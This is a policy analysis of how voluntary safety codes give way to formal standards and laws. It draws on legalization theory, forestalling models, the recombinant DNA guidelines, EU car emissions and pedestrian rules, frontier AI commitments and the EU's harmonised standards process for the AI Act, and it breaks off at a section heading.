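# How voluntary safety codes change when formal standards replace them

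## Voluntary codes, formal standards and how to measure the change between them

A voluntary safety code is a written set of safety practices that firms agree to follow although no law requires them to. Governments and industries often adopt one as a stopgap while a standards body or legislature prepares something more durable. When drafters write the formal standard or law, they have to decide whether to copy the code, trim it, add to it or start again. Internet companies, banks and food producers have gone through this change, and developers of advanced AI are going through it now. The safety requirements on firms can become stricter, looser, or different in ways that are not clearly either. Telling these outcomes apart requires defined terms and a way to measure the change.

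### The instruments

Soft law means written commitments or guidance that shape conduct but cannot be legally enforced. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, gives the example of the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 40 countries have endorsed them, but a country that ignores them faces no legal penalty. A frontier safety framework, a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, is also soft law unless a statute holds the developer to it.

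An interim code is a voluntary code meant to apply only until a formal standard or law replaces it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one, since the EU's AI Act lets developers rely on it until a European standard exists. Part of that code covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have extra safety duties.

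A formal standard is a specification that a recognised standards body or regulator adopts under set procedures. A standard is formal because of how it is adopted, so it can still be entirely voluntary. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 as the first international standard for managing AI systems within an organisation, carries no penalties, and Pasqua lists it as soft law. Other formal standards are binding because a regulator issues them as rules or a statute requires firms to follow them.

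The EU has its own type of standard, the harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards covering ten areas of high-risk AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission judged that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard because its goals and definitions do not match what the Act requires, so it requested a new one.

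Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that a firm following it complies with the law it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the AI Act, and builds it to a cited standard on human oversight. A regulator who thinks the oversight inadequate has to prove it. The Commission describes this benefit as unique to harmonised standards, so a firm that follows a code of practice does not get it. The presumption is a kind of safe harbour, a rule that treats a firm as compliant if it does everything on a list. The contents of the list matter a great deal, because firms have a strong reason to do what is on it and much less reason to do anything else.

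### Hardening in one respect, softening in another

People often describe the passage from code to law as hardening, as if a rule moved along a single line from soft to hard. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, split that line into three. (The group included Duncan Snidal, and the scheme often goes under the names of Abbott and Snidal.) Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the actors it addresses. Precision is the degree to which it defines, without ambiguity, the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, and possibly to make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and each can move without the others. Abbott and colleagues rated a range of international agreements as high or low on each:

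| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

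If governments turned a text like Agenda 21 into a treaty like the Vienna Convention, they would raise its obligation but lower its precision and delegation, so the result would not simply be "harder". Negotiators fairly often make such trades. The UN climate convention, for example, is legally binding, but countries are expected to act only after considering their own development priorities. Sometimes only one dimension changes. The ozone treaties were binding from the start, and the Montreal Protocol mostly added precision two years later. "Hardening" therefore needs a qualifier each time: more binding, more precise or more strictly enforced.

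None of the three dimensions measures how much a rule requires. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave substance and stringency out of their definition, since a declaration with no legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty. Even a precise rule may have no effect on behaviour. In their example, drivers on a road normally do 50 miles per hour and understand "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed. That vague instruction slows them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them at all.

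### Trial run or substitute

There are two rival expectations about what a voluntary period does to the law that comes after it.

Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that voluntary practice works as a trial run for AI legislation. Legislators who regulate a new technology have to anticipate harms that few people have studied and rely on immature safety techniques, and a rule based on a bad guess can prevent more good than harm. A voluntary period shows them which practices firms can carry out. Wildeford describes a sequence in which single companies write internal policies, governments and companies build joint pledges on them, and the practices that prove workable become industry best practice. Legislators then step in if too few firms follow best practice or if it falls short, and they may add requirements that no company volunteered. His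 precedent is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations before regulators built federal rules on them. The voluntary stage can also have legal effects, because courts that decide negligence cases look at what comparable firms do.

Pasqua similarly calls soft law a "living laboratory" for later rules, and traces the AI Act's transparency and accountability requirements to guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. If this view is right, the law should impose roughly the same requirements as the code, or more, and should apply to firms that never signed it.

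Wildeford qualifies his support. He notes that companies can leave a voluntary commitment at any time, as Google did in 2025 when it removed a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. A firm that keeps costly promises also falls behind rivals that do not. And aviation had decades to move from voluntary codes to formal standards, which AI may not have.

The other expectation is that voluntary practice is a substitute for law. Firms may act voluntarily to make binding regulation less likely, later or weaker, which is called forestalling. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017), voters, environmental activists and government officials were told about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. One of the three researchers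 explained in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that firms try to signal that they are already dealing with the problem, so that onerous rules look unnecessary. Even when regulation does eventually come, voluntary action can delay it. In the formal model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

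*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives a sceptical account of the leading AI developers' pledges. The companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, and can revise the commitments alone. A trial under those conditions would produce little evidence that an outsider could use.

Other experiments have found weaker effects, or effects in the opposite direction. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, report that announced changes in corporate practice can raise public support for legislation, with differences by political orientation. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 participants. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on support for bottle-deposit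 laws. Walmart's efforts on insecticides that harm bees raised support for regulating them by about 3 points out of 100. The second experiment suggested that this effect may have been small because two responses partly offset each other. Participants who read about Walmart thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for it, but they also thought the problem was on its way to being fixed, which was associated with less. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test of industry-wide action, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop of under two points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information.

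Both mechanisms are probably real, and their effects on public opinion seem nearly to cancel out. But these studies measure public attitudes, and lobbyists who cite a voluntary code talk to legislators directly. Malhotra and colleagues also saw support for regulation fall only when nearly every company in the industry had joined the voluntary effort. This complicates their result, because a successful trial run would also have near-universal participation.

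### Stringency, coverage, compliance and harm

Legal form and public attitudes are both some distance from safety. A more direct yardstick comes from the study of treaties. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, writing in Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), treats the effectiveness of an international regime as a function of the ambition of its provisions, the level of participation and the degree of compliance. For safety rules the equivalents are:

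- stringency: how much a rule demands of those who follow it
- coverage: the share of relevant firms or products to which the rule applies
- compliance: the share of those covered who do what the rule says

Where data exist, a fourth measure is harm itself, such as injuries, infections or money lost to fraud. This measure matters most, but changes in it are usually the hardest to attribute to the rule because many other things also affect harm.

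Bodansky separates the first three because making a rule binding can improve one and damage another. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol partly because the protocol's emission targets were legally binding. The Copenhagen Accord, which was not binding, arguably drew pledges from far more countries than a binding version would have. He adds that nobody has managed to measure the net effect of legal form, because that would require varying an agreement's form while holding everything else constant.

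Coverage and compliance are easy to confuse. Twenty AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including a promise to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not done so, which puts compliance with that promise at 60%. This figure doesn't cover developers who never signed.

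A simple accounting sum combines stringency, coverage and compliance, giving every requirement equal weight:

score = number of requirements × share of products that meet them

The share of products that meet the requirements is coverage multiplied by compliance. If the other products are counted as having no protections, the score is the average number of protections per product on the market.

In an invented example, a voluntary code sets 13 requirements for a household device. Firms that make 40% of the devices sign it, and half of their devices meet all 13 requirements, so 20% of the market complies. Multiplying the number of requirements by the share of devices that comply gives a score of 13 × 0.20 = 2.6. A law then replaces the code. It keeps only 3 of the requirements but applies to every seller, and 90% of devices comply, so the score is 3 × 0.90 = 2.7. By this measure, the average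 device is very slightly better protected than before, even though the law dropped ten requirements. If it had kept only two, the score would have been 1.8.

The sum is useful mainly because people often compare the two lists of requirements and nothing else. But it doesn't show several factors, any of which can reverse the result.

Some requirements matter more than others. Suppose that one of the ten discarded requirements, say a duty to supply security updates, prevents as much harm as five ordinary ones. The code's score becomes 17 × 0.20 = 3.4, and the law's stays at 2.7. Similarly, the share of products that comply counts a niche device as much as a best-seller unless it is weighted by sales. In a field where a few firms create most of the danger, 90% compliance means little if the most dangerous firm doesn't comply.

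The average of 2.7 also rests on the assumption that the makers of the best 20% of devices stop meeting the 10 requirements left out of the law. If they keep meeting all 13 while another 70% of the market meets only the 3 in the law, the average is 4.7.

The raw score also counts products that would have complied anyway. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that high compliance with treaties often reflects how little the treaties ask: states agree to do little more than they would have done without one. The same problem affects safety law, particularly when the drafters have picked the requirements that industry finds easiest. The remedy is to subtract the share of products that would have met the requirements anyway. If 85% of devices would have met the three legal requirements without the law, the law's own contribution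 is 3 × (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.15. If half of the devices that complied with the code would have done so without it, the code's contribution was 13 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 1.3. On those numbers the code contributed far more than the law, although its raw score was lower. However, nobody observes the share to be subtracted, and estimates of it depend on what firms were doing before the rule appeared.

### When looser rules are not erosion

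Erosion is a loss of safety content, coverage or compliance during the transition. A falling score can indicate erosion, but it can also reflect a justified correction, as when a regulator loosens a rule because new evidence shows that the hazard is smaller than people feared.

The American rules on recombinant DNA research are a well-documented case. The technique moves genes from one species into the cells of another, and scientists who worked with it were themselves the ones who warned of its risks. In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and their report recommended going ahead with most of the work under containment.

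The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines on that basis in mid-1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, equivalent to a hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists handled everything through glove ports in airtight cabinets. There were also three levels of biological containment, which relied on microbes with a limited ability to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines specified the combination of physical and biological containment required for each kind of permitted experiment, and they prohibited some experiments.

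At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies then adopted them for the work they funded. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached the floor of either house. Most companies complied voluntarily. No national statute ever replaced the guidelines, but the case is still useful for studying what happened to their requirements.

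In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH issued revised guidelines that lowered the containment level for experiments in general and exempted those with the least potential for harm. Johnson (1982) records the steps that followed in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. In January 1980 NIH reduced containment for some experiments with K-12, which was the host in about 80% of all studies. It did the same for additional host cells in November 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines.

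The 1978 revision broadened oversight but made the rules less demanding. NIH enlarged its advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics or public health, and required every local biosafety committee to include two people from outside the institution. It also added a procedure for future changes, with public notice, comment and an open meeting.

The loosening also stopped short of making the guidelines voluntary. In April 1981 the committee considered a proposal from the scientists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code and abolish all penalties. A working group rejected voluntary status. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from Susan Gottesman, the group's chair, which kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. NIH published it that April.

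This relaxation looks justified. NIH had evidence about K-12 before it loosened the rules for K-12, loosened them most where the evidence was best, and published its reasons. In 1983 Talbot, an NIH official, wrote that more than ten years of experiments and millions of clones had revealed no actual hazard. But NIH settled its formal plan for assessing the risks only in September 1979, so the first large loosening relied on the agreement of experts at Falmouth and later workshops, in a field whose members had an interest in getting on with their experiments. Commercial interest in biotechnology and a wider push for deregulation were also growing in those years, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the pace of the loosening.

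Each of these steps would count as a loss in the accounting sum. Whether a loss is erosion depends on whether the people who loosened the rule had learned something about the risk or only about the cost of complying.

### Frontier AI commitments, 2023 to 2026

In frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), companies and governments have moved from first pledges to first statutes in about two and a half years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from outside the United States and Europe, such as those of NAVER in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

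| Date | Commitment or law |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit commitments |
| 2024 | NAVER's AI Safety Framework |
| February 2025 | Frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, around the Paris summit |
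| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) signed |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act signed |
| January 2026 | SB 53 in force |

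## Whether a voluntary code delays or weakens the binding rule

### Volunteering just enough

Forestalling regulation costs firms money, so they have reason to spend no more on it than necessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how much is necessary. In the model, people who want a stricter rule have to organise, raise money and lobby, and they will do so only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Firms can discourage them by narrowing the gap between what the industry already does and what a law would require.

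Economists had long studied how an established company tries to keep a rival out of its market, usually by making entry less profitable, for instance by building a factory big enough to flood the market. Maxwell and colleagues apply this idea to politics, where firms keep the public from getting involved by making it better off instead.

In a simplified example, a law would set a safety level of 10, each unit of safety is worth 10 to the public, and a campaign for the law costs 30 and always succeeds. If firms have already volunteered level v, then:

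gain from campaigning = 10 × (10 − v)

At level 6, a campaign would gain the public 40 and cost 30, so the public campaigns. At level 7, the gain is 30, which no longer exceeds the cost, so firms stop there. Firms would have to go up to level 9 if the campaign cost 10, and wouldn't have to do anything if it cost 100.

At level 7 the public gets safety worth 70 and spends nothing on a campaign. Under the law it would get safety worth 100 but spend 30 on campaigning, which also leaves 70. If each unit of safety costs the firms 6, they pay 42 instead of 60 and save whatever they would have spent on fighting the campaign. The firms gain and the public loses nothing, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Maxwell and colleagues establish conditions under which self-regulation has this result once the costs of influencing policy are included. The law would provide three more units of safety,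 and the voluntary outcome is as good for the public only because nobody has to pay for a campaign.

The result depends on who counts as the public. Suppose each unit of safety is worth another 10 to people who cannot campaign, such as foreigners or children. If everyone is counted, the voluntary outcome is now worth 140 − 42 = 98, while the law is worth 200 − 60 − 30 = 110. Firms still stop at level 7, because the people who would lose most from the missing three units cannot threaten them with a campaign.

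Firms also do less when the campaign might fail. If it has an even chance of success, its expected gain is halved and firms can stop at level 4. The example assumes that the public can see what level firms have reached and that firms stay there. If firms can slip back to level 5 without anyone noticing, they have good reason to, and a public that has disbanded its campaign must pay 30 to start another.

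Maxwell and colleagues also used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals as membership grew. This fits the model, but it does not establish that the cuts prevented any law. Conservationists can also boycott companies, so the cuts could have been a response to that pressure instead. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, firms self-regulate to avoid or end boycotts when no regulator is active, and activists gain at the firms' expense.

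### What people ask of government after a voluntary programme

If forestalling depends on what the public thinks it has to gain, voluntary programmes should reduce demand for regulation, as they did in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. Of the three groups studied, the activists are probably the most informative because they would have to run a campaign. The researchers reached them with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organisation.

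The arithmetic above may explain why the effect depended on nearly the whole industry taking part. If firms that make 80% of the products adopt level 7 and the rest do nothing, the average level is 5.6. A campaign would gain the public 44, so it would still go ahead. To prevent it, the signatories would have to reach level 8.75. Each firm would also prefer the others to bear the cost. Forestalling a campaign is therefore easiest for an industry with few firms or a strong trade association.

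Dana and Nadler report that changes in corporate practice can increase support for legislation. Their two studies asked about laws that would mandate practices companies had just adopted, such as cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry, while Malhotra and colleagues were interested in laws much stricter than the voluntary programme, so both results can be true. A voluntary code may make people more willing to support a law that matches it but less willing to support a stricter one, which would pull the eventual law towards the level of the code. Neither team tested this directly.

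The effect on demand for stricter laws may also be small, as the repeat of the industry-wide test by Kim, Macey and Underhill suggested. A small shift matters more when the campaign or vote is already close. Survey experiments record what people want shortly after reading a description of a programme, usually without an activist group arguing that it is inadequate. They do not track whether those people later donate, lobby or vote differently, or whether a legislature passes a different law.

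### Promises with penalties in a model of an AI race

Nobody can enforce the voluntary programmes in those experiments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines safety commitments that developers are free to refuse but are penalised for breaking, and compares them with a penalty on all unsafe development.

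In their model, two developers race for a large prize. At each step a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skip them and move faster. If it skips them, there is some probability that a disaster wipes out its winnings. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the probability of disaster is 60%. Leaving out small running costs and profits, each developer's expected winnings, as a share of the prize per unit of time, are:

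| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe developers split the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and takes the whole prize, but has a 40% chance of keeping it. Its expected payoff is therefore 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the safe developer gets nothing. Two unsafe developers expect 0.3 each. Each developer does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were safe.

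This conflict between individual and collective interest exists only in a middle range of risk. At a speed advantage of 1.5, that range is a disaster probability of about 33% to 78%. Above it, developers that take precautions do well enough for others to copy them without enforcement. Below it, fast development is better for everyone in the model. At a 20% risk, for example, two unsafe developers have an expected payoff of 0.6 each, compared with 0.5 each for two safe ones.

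A strong penalty on all unsafe development solves the problem in the middle range, but it also suppresses risk-taking in the low range, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. A regulator could avoid this by penalising only in the middle range, but early in a technology's life it rarely knows how large the risk is.

Han and colleagues work around the regulator's ignorance by letting developers choose whether to commit to safety. Each developer can offer to commit before the race, and the commitment takes effect only if both do. If a developer commits and then skips precautions, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to commit faces no penalty.

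Refusing to commit still has a downside, because the committed developers that do best in the model take precautions only with a partner that has also committed. Against a refuser, they skip precautions too. At a 60% risk, a refuser therefore expects a payoff of 0.3, instead of the 0.6 it would get against a rival that always takes precautions. Two committed developers expect 0.5 each, so commitment spreads. At a 20% risk, refusers expect 0.6 against the committed pair's 0.5, so commitment dies out. In both cases, the developers reach the outcome that the model counts as best without anyone having to measure the risk in advance.

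However, the commitments depend on an effective penalty. In the simulations, the penalty cut a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, slower than a safe developer's. Commitments worked well when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher by 0.3, but some cheats survived when it slowed the punisher by 1, which brought it to a standstill. The model also assumes that a developer always finds out when its partner has cheated.

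The model's definition of the best outcome deserves more scepticism than its mechanism. In the model, a disaster wipes out the developer's winnings but harms nobody else. Suppose it also harms outsiders by an amount equal to the prize. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers would then produce 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9 for society, compared with 1.0 from two safe ones. The risk above which safety is better for society drops from 33% to about 17%, and it falls further as the harm to outsiders grows. Refusing would still be profitable. Maxwell and colleagues' result has the same weakness, because it also depends on whether the people who bear the harm are included.

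Conditional commitment is also a dangerous way to discourage refusal when the risk is severe, because if one developer refuses, both drop their precautions. Han and colleagues analyse commitments only between pairs of developers. They expect the same qualitative results with more participants but leave larger groups to later work. If one developer in a race of ten refused, the other nine would have to decide how to respond.

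The paper therefore supports commitments backed by something like a contract, but offers little support for pledges such as the 2023 White House commitments, which set no penalty for a company that broke them.

### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

European carmakers made a promise with no penalty for breaking it, and the EU later replaced it with a law, so the outcome can be compared with the theory. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2007), the European Commission formally announced a target in 1995 to cut new cars' average carbon dioxide emissions to 120 grams per kilometre by 2005. In 1996 EU ministers changed the date to 2005 "or 2010 at the latest", and by 2007 the target had slipped three times.

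The Commission itself had invited voluntary commitments by making them part of its 1995 strategy, along with consumer information and taxes. In 1998 ACEA, the European manufacturers' association, promised to reach an average of 140 g/km of CO2 by 2008, and the Japanese and Korean associations promised the same for 2009. According to DieselNet's reference page *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, ACEA's target was a 25% cut from the 1995 level of 186 g/km, with an interim range of 165 to 170 g/km for 2003. Each association's members had to reach the target collectively, so no company could break the promise by itself.

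| | Average for new cars (g/km) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 186 | 1995 |
| Original political target | 120 | 2005 |
| ACEA's promise | 140 | 2008 |
| ACEA's measured average | 152.3 | 2008 |
| Measured average, all new cars in the EU | 145.7 | 2009 |
| First legal limit | 130 | 2012, in full from 2015 |
| Second legal target | 95 | 2020 |

The political target required a cut of 66 grams, of which ACEA promised 46 and delivered about 34. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) concludes that ACEA missed its target and that the Japanese and Korean makers came very close to theirs, at 142.6 and 141.8 grams. But the two Asian associations had an extra year, during which the financial crisis pushed buyers towards smaller cars. In 2008 all three associations were within about two grams of one another.

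Some of the improvement came from a switch from petrol to diesel. Monitoring data from the European Commission (2010) show that diesel cars, which emitted less carbon dioxide per kilometre than petrol cars, rose from 31.0% of new cars in 2000 to 51.9% in 2007. Average emissions from all new cars fell by 13.5 grams per kilometre over the same period. The switch accounts for roughly four of those grams if one uses the emissions gap between the fuels in 2000, or roughly one if one uses the much smaller gap in 2007. Most of the rest came from lower official figures for petrol cars.

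The promise probably did delay legislation. ACEA's average was 162.5 in 2003, better than the interim range, which gave the Commission little reason to legislate. The average then fell by only one gram between 2004 and 2006. In February 2007, before the promise fell due, the Commission announced that it would propose a law. This roughly fits the forestalling model, in which firms either do enough or face regulation, but the model leaves out time. These firms had promised to meet a distant deadline, and their shortfall took years to become obvious.

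It is harder to say whether the promise weakened the law. In DW's news report *EU Climate Goals Cut*, a spokesperson for Transport & Environment complained that the Commission's plans rewarded the industry for failure with a weaker target. Günther Verheugen, the industry commissioner, replied that the scheme was the most ambitious of its kind in the world. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams through engine technology and left the remaining ten grams to other measures, such as better tyres and biofuels. The law therefore demanded more than the industry had promised, but less from engines than the original political target. However, governments had begun to postpone that target two years before ACEA promised anything, which suggests that they had their own doubts about reaching it.

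The law was considerably stricter than the voluntary commitment in other respects. Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay a premium if it missed. Manufacturers could form pools and meet their targets jointly. According to a European Parliament summary, the targets were phased in to allow for the industry's planning and production cycles. Only 65% of a manufacturer's new cars counted in 2012, rising to 75% in 2013, 80% in 2014 and 100% in 2015.

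The phase-in made the first year easy. According to the European Commission, 65% of the new cars registered in 2009 already averaged less than 130 grams, so the industry as a whole had met the 2012 requirement three years early. Carmakers may have been making these cuts anyway, but the Commission also thinks they may have begun to prepare for the law before it applied. That would fit the 13-gram fall in the average between 2007 and 2009, which was nearly as large as the fall over the previous seven years. The financial crisis and government schemes for scrapping old cars also contributed, and the data can't separate these causes.

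The voluntary period did serve as a trial run in one way, because the 2009 law built on a scheme the EU had set up in 2000 to monitor emissions from new cars. The law also counted only what the official laboratory test measured, as the commitments had, and that turned out to be a serious flaw. The European Court of Auditors (2024), in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars*, found that the average real-world emissions of new cars did not fall between 2009 and 2019. Manufacturers had concentrated on lowering emissions in the laboratory rather than on the road.

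For about a decade, the limit was binding and the official averages fell, but the cars emitted as much on the road as before. A more realistic test became compulsory for new models in 2017 and closed many of the loopholes. Real-world emissions started to drop significantly in 2020, when the stricter targets took effect and sales of electric cars rose. The auditors found no such drop in cars with combustion engines. The change from promise to law had little effect on harm, the most important measure, until the EU tightened both the target and the test.

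### The carmakers' promise on pedestrians

The industry's promise on pedestrian safety delayed a binding rule for much less time. In 2001 ACEA promised that new models would pass pedestrian crash tests in two stages, the first from 2005 and a stricter one from 2010. It also promised to fit anti-lock brakes to all new cars. The European Parliament pressed for legislation anyway, and in November 2003 Directive 2003/102/EC made two stages of tests binding, before the first stage had begun.

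The directive also called for a review of whether the second stage was feasible, and the requirements changed at this point. In the tests, a laboratory fires dummy heads and legs at the front of a car. The second stage would have fired the heads at 40 km/h and limited the head-injury score to 1,000 across the whole bonnet test area. Regulation (EC) No 78/2009, which replaced the directive, reduced the speed to 35 km/h and allowed scores of up to 1,700 on a third of the area. It raised the permitted bending of the knee from 15 to 19 degrees. It also removed the pass mark from a test of the upper leg against the front edge of the bonnet, keeping the test only for monitoring.

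The regulation kept the 40 km/h speed for the lower-leg test and the limit on how far the knee may shear sideways. Its limits were stricter than those of the first stage, which had allowed 21 degrees of knee bending and head-injury scores of up to 2,000 on part of the bonnet. In exchange for the relaxed tests, it required brake assist, a system that detects an emergency stop and applies full braking force even if the driver presses the pedal too gently.

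EU legislators justified the exchange with a study that found that brake assist and the modified tests together would protect pedestrians better than the earlier requirements. If the study was right, the exchange improved safety despite the looser crash limits. It also changed the kind of protection, since brake assist can prevent a collision only if the driver brakes, while a softer bonnet also protects a pedestrian the driver never saw.

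## Who writes the formal standard and by what voting rule

EU legislators wrote the pedestrian crash limits into the law itself, so anyone could compare the old numbers with the new ones. Since 1985, however, they have often confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems, so a committee that meets in private decides much of what the Act will require in practice.

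### The request and the first draft

The Commission starts the process by sending a request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It chooses the topics and the deadline, and it can raise the demands at this point. The bodies' technical boards then vote on whether to accept the request. The Commission sent its first AI request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before legislators had adopted the AI Act, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025.

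A standardisation request can't be much more precise than the law it supports. Under a recital in the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, legal requirements should be precisely defined so that standards bodies do not misinterpret them. The AI Act is vague in places. For example, it requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but it doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable in a system that ranks job applicants. A vaguer law gives whoever drafts the standard more influence over how strict the requirements are.

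Experts in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, draft the standards for AI. They join through national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, and write the drafts in five working groups. The most detailed account of their work is *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told the group that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies send in their internal policies, because a standard close to their own policy is easier for them to comply with. Voluntary practice can thus pass directly into the formal standard, which favours firms that already have a policy over people who want a stricter one.

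Under CEN-CENELEC (2026) rules, drafters must establish whether an acceptable international standard already exists before writing a new one. For AI, this led to a long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the Commission later ruled unsuitable. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to use it for quality management. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also the editor for the European item.

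The main objection was to how ISO/IEC 42001 defines "risk". The standard uses the word to mean risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own opportunities and profit. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed work on quality management for more than a year.

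International standards also contain many recommendations, which firms can ignore. Only requirements count towards the presumption of conformity, so the European drafters have to turn recommendations into requirements or write new requirements. Each conversion raises the demands on firms and gives them a reason to object.

A working group's draft goes to the full committee when the convenor judges, with the group's agreement, that its members have reached consensus. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* describes consensus among all interested parties as an essential characteristic of a European standard. In practice, the committee's chair looks for agreement, and if that fails, the national bodies can decide by majority. A determined minority can slow a draft at this stage but probably can't stop it.

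### Public enquiry and national vote

The next step is the enquiry, in which national bodies collect public comments for 12 weeks, or 16 if one of them requests an extension by the deadline, and vote on the draft. The committee must then decide how to handle each comment. The enquiry is the last good opportunity for outsiders to strengthen the text. If the vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it may skip the final vote and publish. The committee may also hold a second enquiry, but if that shows no consensus, it must abandon the project or consider publishing the text as a lesser kind of document.

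Otherwise the national bodies have eight weeks for a formal vote on the final text. They cannot attach conditions to their votes, and the committee can make further technical changes only in exceptional cases, to avoid a deficient standard. A national body that finds the text too weak must either accept it or vote to have no standard, at least for now.

In CEN, a standard passes if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes. Abstentions don't count in either body. For standards requested by the Commission, both bodies count the votes twice, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members, the national bodies of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The second count was introduced after an EU regulation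 and applies to work launched from July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023).

If the Blue-type count is positive, the standard passes even if the full membership has rejected it. If only the full membership is in favour, the technical board discusses the matter and, if it can't reach consensus, decides by a weighted vote of the Blue-type members. Britain's national body can therefore help draft an AI standard but can't determine whether it passes.

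A few large countries can still block a draft standard. Germany, France and the Netherlands have about 37% of the population of the European Economic Area, which is enough under CEN's rule to defeat a draft if every country votes, even if all the others support it. They could reject the text because it is too strict or because it is too lax, and in either case the immediate result would be that firms had no standard to follow.

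### The Commission's review

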